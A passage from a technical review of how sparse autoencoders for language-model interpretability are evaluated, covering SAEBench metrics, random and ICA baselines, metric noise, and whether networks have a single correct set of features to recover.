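| Ideal amplitude mask | 12.8 | 26.6 |
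| Ideal binary mask | 13.5 | 13.4 |
| Conv-TasNet | 14.6 | – |
| Phase-sensitive mask | 16.4 | 18.3 |

Conv-TasNet beat three of the four oracles without access to the true voices. It could do so because a mask changes the strength of each cell but not its phase. Suppose the two voices are equally strong in a cell but a quarter of a cycle apart. Even the best multiplier, 0.5, leaves an error with half the energy of the wanted voice. Conv-TasNet doesn't have this limit because it works on the waveform, using a learned transform. The amplitude mask gives every cell the correct strength, and correcting the phases as well more than doubles its score in decibels.

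An oracle mask is therefore an upper bound only for methods that also use masks. Music separation systems that matched oracle masks in the 2018 SiSEC campaign had come close to the limit of masking, but other methods can in principle score higher. The only upper bound that holds for every method is the true voice, which has an infinite SI-SDR.

### What SAEBench measures

Nobody can build an oracle from a language model's true features, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected eight of these scores in *SAEBench* and applied them to more than 200 SAEs. They argue that good reconstruction from few active latents isn't enough. An infinitely wide SAE with a separate latent for every possible activation vector could reconstruct everything using one active latent per input, yet it would explain nothing.

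Two of the eight scores measure feature absorption and how well the SAE can make a model forget a subject. The other six are:

- **Loss recovered.** Replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.
- **Automated interpretation.** Have a language model describe a latent, then test whether the description predicts which passages activate it.
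- **Sparse probing.** Choose the latents whose average activations differ most between texts with and without a concept, such as being in French, and train a classifier on those latents alone.
- **RAVEL.** Copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still thinks its people speak French. The score averages the success of the intended change and the absence of others.
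- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR).** Train a classifier to recognise doctors from biographies in which all the doctors are men, so that it can rely on gender. Then set the latents most associated with gender to zero, and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns on balanced biographies.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP).** Train a classifier for each of several professions and set the latents that matter most for one of them to zero. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the others'.

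Loss recovered has a floor and a ceiling built in. If H is the model's prediction loss with the reconstruction, H₀ its loss when the activations are all zero, and H₁ its normal loss, the score is

(H − H₀) / (H₁ − H₀)

Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.5, and its loss is 10 when the activations are replaced with zeros and 3 when they are replaced with the SAE's reconstruction. The score is then 0.93. But zeros are a very weak baseline. If the baseline used the average activations instead and gave a loss of 5, the same SAE would score 0.80.

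### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues propose stronger floors. They train an SAE as usual but prevent part of it from learning, in one of three ways:

- In the frozen decoder baseline, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
- In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
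- In the frozen encoder baseline, the encoder's directions stay random, so chance largely decides which inputs activate each latent. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues' headline comparison is that the baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretation against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. These figures take the best baseline for each score. The full results for BatchTopK are more mixed:

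| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every evaluation. The frozen decoder does well on probing but badly on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. The frozen encoder is behind on both, and only about 30% of its latents score above 0.7 on automated interpretation.

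RAVEL scores also make the differences between SAEs look smaller than they are. An edit that changed nothing would fail completely at the intended change but leave everything else intact, so it should average about 0.5. The frozen decoder's score exceeds 0.5 by only a quarter as much as the trained SAE's does. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines between 0.49 and 0.51, probably because none of the SAEs could make the edit at that layer.

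Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE with three seeds and tested whether the fully trained SAEs beat the baselines. The difference was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With only three seeds, real differences could easily have gone undetected in the other comparisons. So trained SAEs usually beat the baselines, but often by too little for a high score to be good evidence that an SAE has found real features.

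### How random the baselines are

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen decoder can't find real features because, with their settings, the chance that a given feature lies within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction is less than one in 10³¹⁵. The calculation is correct, but a latent can be useful without matching a feature that closely. The 0.8 limit allows a latent to turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, while the nearest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1. This means the soft-frozen SAE can learn a good deal about the features.

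Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. The table's second column gives the highest cosine a latent can reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. The last row is a frozen decoder with uniformly random directions. The frozen decoder in the previous table had an advantage, because the researchers drew its directions to follow the main directions of variation in real activations.

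| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with the feature | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The RAVEL score barely changes until the directions can hardly move, then drops sharply. Roughly correct directions seem to be enough for a good score, but random ones aren't. This supports Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that a good score doesn't guarantee accurate features, but not the stronger interpretation that learning makes no difference to the score.

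Sparse probing shows no such pattern, because it never uses the decoder. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder directions of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, giving every latent another latent's direction. The other control was an SAE with all its weights random and the same average number of active latents.

| SAE | Sparse probing (5 latents) | Automated interpretation | RAVEL | SCR (10 latents) |
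| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Entirely random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

Freezing the decoder is a weak test of the probing and interpretation scores, because the encoder can still learn and an SAE with a useless decoder gets full marks on both. The fully random SAE does much worse than the original on every score, which partly answers the worry that SAEs can't beat random baselines. But its probing accuracy is 0.744, far above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and someone without this control might take that for a sign of real features.

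SAEs might also represent a concept with a group of latents, none of which is meaningful alone. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and edit latents one at a time, so relying on groups would undermine the main uses of SAEs. They also tested classifiers with five latents, and the best baselines were still only 3–8% behind, but five latents out of 73,728 may be too few to test this idea. They say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not judging SAEs themselves.

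### SAEs trained on random networks

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions. One had the model's initial weights from before training, and others had new random weights of the same typical size as the trained ones. As a further control, they gave a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

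Automated interpretation scores overlapped for the trained and random versions of the largest model. The control with random inputs scored near chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure. Reconstruction scores were also often similar for trained and random models.

Heap and colleagues suggest that text has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. A network with random weights still gives the word "bank" a consistent vector, and an SAE can learn a latent for it. The explanation "active on the word *bank*" is correct, and the latent represents something present in the activations. The high score is misleading only if we take it as evidence of what the network learned.

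To look for a difference, the researchers used entropy to measure how many distinct tokens activate each latent. A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed lower, because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens. Entropy doesn't directly measure abstractness, since a latent that responds to unrelated words also has high entropy, as the random-input control did.

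Other experiments have separated trained from random networks more clearly. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which interpretation scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and they found larger gaps in their own smallest models. SAEs also extracted much more about chess from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think board games may differ from text because useful chess concepts, such as a fork, aren't necessarily rare. Stability might also separate the two kinds of network, since Gerasimov and colleagues found few stable latents in a random GPT-2.

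Comparing a trained network with a random one tests whether a score measures what the network learned, while comparing a trained SAE with a frozen one tests whether it measures what the SAE learned. A score fails a test if it is equally high for the baseline, and it could pass either test and fail the other.

### ICA as a baseline

A random baseline is easy to beat, so SAEs are also worth comparing with a good older method. Liu and Han argue that researchers have underestimated ICA because they used a version that works poorly on language models. For example, an influential early SAE study used a standard FastICA program as its baseline. Tokens with unusually long activation vectors can dominate its fit, and the program rejects a whole layer if even one component fails to converge.

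ICA Lens, Liu and Han's method, makes three changes:

1. It scales every activation vector to length one.
2. If some components don't settle, it still accepts the layer as long as 95% of them do, and marks the rest as unstable.
3. If that fails too, it halves the number of components and tries again.

The standard procedure accepted two of GPT-2's 12 layers when run on a million activations per layer. With the first two changes, it accepted ten, in 21.5% fewer iterations. For comparison, each SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

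Liu and Han then compared ICA with public SAEs on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. An ICA component can be negative, so they treated its positive and negative sides as separate latents. ICA was competitive with the SAEs on sparse probing and consistently better than principal component analysis. On TPP, ICA beat the SAEs when the test removed a small or moderate number of latents, but the SAEs caught up when the test removed many.

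This is a much more demanding baseline than a frozen SAE, because ICA can't return more components than the activation space has dimensions. The probing result suggests that detecting the test's concepts, such as languages, professions and news topics, doesn't require the large dictionary that distinguishes an SAE, though detecting rarer concepts might. According to Chanin, other work found that SAE latents detect concepts less accurately than logistic regression on the activations. That classifier is a useful upper reference point, though like an oracle mask it isn't an absolute limit.

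Liu and Han also examined 150 randomly chosen components by hand and were confident of a label for 127. A second expert wrote new sentences to test these labels and found 121 fully supported and the other six partly supported. Liu and Han don't report running the same procedure on random directions or SAE latents, so these results have no baseline for comparison.

### Repeating the same evaluation

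Chanin's audit of SAEBench tests the scores themselves. The first test was to evaluate one SAE five times with different random seeds. Any difference between the results is noise, because the SAE doesn't change. If s is the standard deviation of the five results, two SAEs evaluated once each have to differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before we can be 95% confident that the difference is real. The factor √2 is there because both results are noisy, and 2.78 allows for estimating s from only five runs.

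The second test was whether a score can distinguish between SAEs. Chanin trained four very different SAEs and evaluated them repeatedly during training. The signal-to-noise ratio is the spread in scores between the SAEs divided by the fluctuation in scores between checkpoints. For the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and measured each score's rank correlation with the MCC. The third test wasn't possible for interpretation and RAVEL, which need real language.

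| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correlation with MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 4.2 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Same, with 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 | 5.4 to 6.6 | – |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 | 1.8 | – |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | 2.6 | – |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 3.5 to 3.9 | 0.65 |
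| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | 1.5 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.04 | 1.1 to 1.6 | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | 1.1 to 1.6 | 0.60 |

The version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five is the most reliable. With the usual five, a single evaluation of each can't detect the difference of 0.03 between Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and their frozen decoder. They averaged over three seeds, but their trained SAEs also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.026. Part of the apparent tie may therefore come from noise in the test.

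Karvonen and colleagues required every SAEBench score to be reproducible. Fixing the random seed is enough to achieve that, but it doesn't make a score reliable, because it hides how much the score could vary with other seeds.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Most papers compare SAEs that are more alike than Chanin's first four, so Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three seeds. Of 34 scores, only seven differed between the variants by clearly more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, including SCR with ten latents, the best variant was different for each seed. The average correlation between the scores' rankings also fell, from 0.44 for the very different SAEs to 0.08 for the similar ones.

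Reconstruction error had the highest signal-to-noise ratio of all the scores, at 14.2, but that doesn't make it the best score, because a consistent score can still be wrong. On SynthSAEBench, the SAE that reconstructed best was among the worst at recovering features.

SCR and TPP scores also fell as training went on when the test removed 500 latents, and SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even when it removed only ten. Chanin takes this as a sign that the scores are faulty. That assumes training improves SAEs in every way, which isn't certain, since lower reconstruction error can go with more blending. The comparison with planted features is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

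### A perfect SAE that doesn't win

Chanin's synthetic test included a perfect SAE, which had the true directions of the 4,096 most frequent features and their exact values on every input. Eleven of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect SAE on SCR at its standard setting of ten latents.

If an imperfect SAE outscores the perfect SAE on the SCR test, the metric must be at fault, because the perfect SAE has the correct answer for every feature in the test. Conv-TasNet beating an oracle mask was less damaging to its metric, since the mask was only the best answer of a certain kind.

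A likely reason is that SCR always removes the same number of latents. In the perfect SAE, one latent contains everything about a single spurious feature, so if the test removes ten latents, the other nine must represent something else. In a worse SAE, several latents may share the spurious feature, so removing ten does less unwanted damage. This would also explain why the correlation with MCC falls from 0.65 to −0.64 as the number of latents removed rises from 10 to 500. The result also depends on the data. Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic data, with five trained SAEs each, and the correlation for ten latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90.

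Sparse probing did better, but it has its own ceiling and can't show which of two good SAEs is better. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP at all. In his audit, TPP with ten latents had no correlation with the recovery of planted features, and the smallest difference it could reliably detect between two SAEs was larger than the average score. This weakens the case for ICA Lens, whose clearest advantage over SAEs was on TPP with small and moderate numbers of latents. Liu and Han cite the audit and say that TPP shouldn't be interpreted on its own. Their sparse probing results are better evidence, but they show only that ICA performs about as well as SAEs.

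### Small differences in audio and SAE scores

Audio researchers went through a similar phase, when they based claims on differences of 0.1 dB, or about 2% in the energy of the error. Le Roux and colleagues criticised those claims. But audio metrics at least give the same score when the same recording is scored twice.

SAE scores also contain noise from the evaluation itself. If a new design improves one-latent sparse probing by 0.01, we would need to evaluate the old and new SAEs about eight times each to detect the difference, by Chanin's formula. With 113 datasets, one evaluation of each should be enough. Neither figure includes the variation between training runs, so we would also need to train each version several times to show that the design is better, and not just that one particular SAE beats another.

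## Whether networks have sources to recover

A recording of two people talking contains two voices whether or not anyone separates them. The tests in the earlier sections take something like this for granted, and it may not be true of a neural network. The argument for borrowing them has four premises:

1. An activation vector is a sparse linear mixture of features.
2. There is one correct set of features.
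3. Researchers know how many features there are, or can estimate it.
4. The network uses the features that a method recovers.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, and different tests depend on different premises.

### Features as directions

The first premise combines superposition with the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues count among the field's core hypotheses. Under this hypothesis, each feature has a single direction.

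Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to do arithmetic with days and months. A circle lies in a plane, so we can still write it as a linear mixture,

x = cos(θ) d₁ + sin(θ) d₂

where θ is the day's position. But d₁ and d₂ mean nothing on their own, and any other pair of perpendicular directions in the plane would do as well.

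In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar curved shapes, or manifolds, for concepts such as age, temperature and colour. An SAE can represent a manifold with a few latents that together span the space it lies in, or with many latents that each cover one stretch of it. In practice, SAEs do some of both. Bhalla and colleagues think this partly explains why SAEs trained with different seeds disagree, because two SAEs can divide the same curve in different places.

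The best reply so far concerns the weekday circle. If it represents time continuously, the points between Wednesday and Thursday should mean something, such as late on Wednesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an early activation around the circle at a constant speed, the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. Mentioning a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation towards the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one or two hours.

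So the circle behaves like seven separate states, which seven ordinary latents could represent. This supports the premise for weekdays but not for temperature or colour, where Bhalla and colleagues saw the model's output change smoothly as they moved between values. Even for weekdays, seven unrelated features would leave out the order of the days around the circle.

### Sums of averages

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the image model DINOv2, proposes a more radical alternative called the Minkowski representation hypothesis. Each concept has a set of prototypes, and an activation vector is a sum of weighted averages of these prototypes, one average for each active concept. For a patch showing a rabbit, the network might add an average of animal prototypes, one of position prototypes (left, centre, right) and one of depth prototypes. Each concept's weighted average follows the hyperspectral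 model, with prototypes as endmembers and weights as abundances.

Theory gives a good reason to expect this. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, outputs a weighted average of vectors, and a layer adds the outputs of several heads. The experimental evidence is weaker, and preliminary by the study's own account. Ten prototypes per image reconstructed the activations with less error than an SAE did, but describing a single image is easier than building one dictionary for all of them.

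If the hypothesis is true, researchers generally can't identify the concepts from one layer's activations. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles and also of three line segments. If the activations fill a hexagon, the network could have two concepts with three prototypes each or three concepts with two each. The proof concerns only which activations are possible, so knowing how often each one occurs might still help. The study suggests looking at attention weights and earlier layers, which can also be recorded.

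### What each SAE design can find

An SAE may also find only the kind of structure its design assumes. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these assumptions from the encoder. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. Suppose a network represents "warm" as 1 along some direction, "hot" as 3, and everything else as 0. A latent that is on at 1 and off at 0 will also be on at 3. If the two concepts are equally common, the latent's F1 score for "warm" can't exceed 0.67.

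Hindupur and colleagues confirmed this with clusters of points in a plane. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, and at most 0.5 on a cluster that it couldn't. TopK SAEs have a different weakness because their number of active latents is fixed. In a test with five concepts of 6 to 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80% of a concept's variance only when it had more active latents than the concept had dimensions.

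They also designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance from a prototype. It reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters, but this test is close to an inverse crime because SpaDE assumes that concepts are clusters. Its latents also matched image classes best on real activations from DINOv2, but those classes exclude one another, which suits SpaDE too. They partly acknowledge this in a stated limitation. The experiments are better evidence that an SAE's design matters than that SpaDE's assumptions are right.

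The network's feature in the "warm" example could instead be temperature, with values 1 and 3, in which case the ReLU latent has recovered it perfectly.

Scores that compare directions and synthetic data built from directions both depend on the first premise. Researchers can plant curves or clusters in the synthetic data instead, as Bhalla and Hindupur did. Random baselines don't depend on the premise, and neither do tests of whether a latent is active on texts with a known label. For a concept that spans several dimensions, though, those tests may need a group of latents.

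### Whether there is one correct set

A network's features may exist only at a chosen level of detail, unlike the speakers in a recording, who exist before it is made. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether SAEs find a unique and complete set of atomic features, which cannot be split into simpler ones.

One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to add latents from a larger SAE. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing something. In GPT-2, an SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in an SAE with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction. This shows that the smaller SAE was incomplete, but it doesn't rule out the existence of a complete set.

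The test of atomicity is more damaging. Leask and colleagues took the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents and trained a second, 2,304-latent SAE on them. The second SAE described each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. For instance, the direction for Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

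The second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain less than 10%, so the structure is real. But a network might have a single feature for Einstein that would split in the same way because its direction overlaps with those of related features.

Sparsity can push SAEs to learn composite latents. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions. An SAE with six latents needs two of them to represent a blue square, but an SAE with nine can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so it needs only one. If the penalty is on the sum of the activations, the penalty for a blue square falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41.

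Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that atomic features exist and prove that no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer features active at a time. A dictionary with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

In the blue square example, nine latents with one active can represent the same inputs as six latents with two active. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the strengths of features that occur together to vary freely. If one input has equal amounts of "blue" and "square" and another has twice as much "square", a single "blue square" latent can't reconstruct both. Whether a network has one correct set of features may therefore depend on how much their strengths vary, which researchers could measure for labelled concepts.

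Peng and colleagues also tested their theory. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents matched a direction in every larger SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while the overlap for principal component analysis was at most 15% and usually near zero.

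Broad latents sometimes disappeared and came back as the SAE grew. The latent for words beginning with "a", for example, got worse at first because narrower latents took over some of its words, but it recovered in the largest SAEs. This decline didn't occur when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs averaged between 35 and 44 active latents at every width from 768 to 98,304, so tight sparsity may have caused some of their composites. The two studies also used different kinds of model. Together they support the weaker premise that many features don't depend on the SAE's width, though a sizeable minority do.

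### Dogs and drums

"Dog" and "golden retriever" show what remains undetermined even if both are real features. Let a be the direction for "dog" and g the perpendicular direction that a network adds for a golden retriever. An ordinary dog is a, and a golden retriever is a + g. For any number λ,

a + g = (1 + λ)a + (g − λa)

so an SAE can give its retriever latent the direction g − λa and adjust the "dog" latent to compensate. At λ = −1, the "dog" latent is off for retrievers, which is feature absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove that the reconstruction is perfect for every value from −1 to 0, and Peng and colleagues point out that positive values work too.

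For any λ above −1, both latents are active on exactly the right inputs. But the retriever directions for λ = 0.5 and λ = −0.5 have a cosine of only 0.6, so a test with a cut-off of 0.7 would count them as different features. For features in a hierarchy, comparing when latents are active is safer than comparing their directions. SynthSAEBench has a planted hierarchy, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to choose one of these descriptions as the truth.

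Audio researchers face the same choice of level. *Why does music source separation benefit from cacophony?* (2024) says that the definition of a source is ambiguous, then adopts the usual four stems. *Toward Deep Drum Source Separation* (2023) treats drums as five sources. Its dataset has separate tracks for nine instruments, but the researchers merged the tom-toms because few people would want to separate them from one another and the number of tom-toms varies between drum kits.

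Some tasks require opposite answers. Someone remixing a song wants the instruments apart, while someone editing a film wants all the music in one track. In *Task-Aware Unified Source Separation*, Saijo, Ebbers and colleagues (2024) trained one network for five such tasks. Without prompts, it scored 2.5 dB on bass in songs and 2.1 dB on sound effects in films. A version that took a prompt for each wanted source scored 5.7 and 7.1 dB.

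A network can also learn finer categories than those in its training labels. *Audio query-based music source separation* (2019) describes a network that was trained only on the four usual stems but could extract a hi-hat when given a recording of one as an example.

Researchers can still evaluate a system when its sources could be defined at more than one level. *Moisesdb* (Pereira, Araújo and colleagues, 2023) provides 240 songs with stems at two levels, so researchers can score a system at either. Peng and colleagues similarly used labels at several levels for places, species and the first letters of words. On average, their two largest SAEs detected the labels best at every level, so one SAE may work for several levels at once.

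Songs still differ from networks because their parts nest inside one another. A drum track is the sum of its instruments, and separate recordings of those instruments exist. In a network, "blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square", and nobody has an equivalent of those recordings. Without one correct set of features, a single MCC against a single list means little, as does a count of missing features. It still makes sense to score a method on a stated list of concepts or to compare repeated runs.

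### How many features there are

In music, the number of sources depends on whether one counts individual instruments or groups of instruments. Kallinen and colleagues split their test songs into ten-second segments, which contained an average of 4.5 groups or 7.0 individual instruments. They told their system which to count, but not how many there were. Its count was wrong by an average of 0.67 for groups and 1.26 for instruments.

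Nobody can calculate such an error for a language model, because the true number of features is unknown. Even with planted features, researchers have to guess which ones to expect a small SAE to learn. In his audit, Chanin assumed that SAEs with 4,096 latents learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent of the 16,384 features, and treated the other 12,288 as beyond their capacity.

Peng and colleagues' second theorem gives this assumption some support. It guarantees that a well-trained SAE with m latents recovers feature i if

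pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of these shares over all but the m most frequent features. In other words, a small SAE finds a feature if the feature is common enough compared with all the features the SAE has to leave out.

The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features the theorem covers grows only as √m. Ignoring the constant, that is 64 features for an SAE with 4,096 latents and 362 for one with 131,072. In SynthSAEBench, about nine of the features active on a typical input rank outside the top 4,096, so T(m) is about 9, while the most frequent feature has a share of only 0.4. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful there, although SAEs do recover many of the features. In simulations, Peng and colleagues also recovered far more features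 than the theorem guarantees.

Researchers need to know the total number of features to say what share of them an SAE has found, or to use the upper limit on recovery derived from agreement between runs. Without that number, they can still ask whether an SAE has found a particular feature, or whether a latent persists as the SAE gets wider.

### Features the network uses

Audio researchers don't need the fourth premise, because a voice doesn't have to affect anything to be a source. Safety researchers usually do, because a latent that matches "deception" but doesn't influence the output would be a poor means of control. A feature can have perfect matching and stability scores even if it has no effect on the network's output.

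Researchers can test whether a latent influences a network's output by setting it to zero or raising it. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that zeroing the latent suggests whether the network needs the feature, and raising it suggests whether the feature is enough to cause a behaviour. These tests are possible because a language model can process the same text repeatedly with one number changed. Nobody can rerun a conversation or a person's thoughts with one source removed, and a satellite image doesn't react when we edit it.

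Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* that a good match can be badly misleading. They trained small transformers on artificial languages. In the language of arithmetic expressions, one SAE latent was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. When they fixed this latent at zero, at its largest value or at minus its largest value, the model still produced the right number of expressions in every example they list. A latent for adjectives in a simple English grammar had no visible effect either.

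Such tests need controls of their own:

- An SAE's reconstruction error changes the output even if nobody edits a latent. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares each edit with an unedited reconstruction.
- *Many Are My Names* (2026) warns that removing one latent can have little effect if others carry the same information, and that raising one can push the network into a state it never normally reaches.
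- Random latents have effects too. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), the effect of selected latents grew steadily with the strength of the edit in 51.8% of cases, which sounds more impressive before we learn that random latents managed 46.6%.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* directly compares matching with intervention. The researchers generated 382,884 sentences with known labels for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and topic, and trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. By the usual scores, most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents.

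For each value of a concept, such as "positive" or "science", they then chose the latent that seemed to influence it most and set that latent to five times its maximum. Classifiers at the network's last layer measured how much each concept changed. Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in all the others. The table shows results for SAEs trained on data where the concepts were nearly uncorrelated. The sparse shift autoencoder learns from contrasts between texts.

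| SAE | Pythia-70M, mean | Pythia-70M, best | Gemma-2-2B, mean | Gemma-2-2B, best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 1.16 |
| TopK | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Sparse shift | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means the unintended changes add up to four times the intended one. They are spread over several concepts, so each is usually smaller than the intended change, but a latent that seemed to represent one concept still had clear effects on others. Some of this may be because the setting, five times the maximum, is far outside the normal range. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap when AI agents searched for useful latents. Several agents found latents that separated two kinds of text almost perfectly, but very few of these latents could steer the model reliably.

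The unintended effects were at least predictable. When the researchers changed two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.93. This suggests a use for the Amari index, the oldest score in this report, although nobody seems to have tried it. We could put the effects in a matrix, with a row for each latent and a column for each concept, and compute the index as if the matrix were P = WA. If the effects also grow in proportion to the size of the edit, inverting the matrix would show which combination of latents changes one concept without changing the others.
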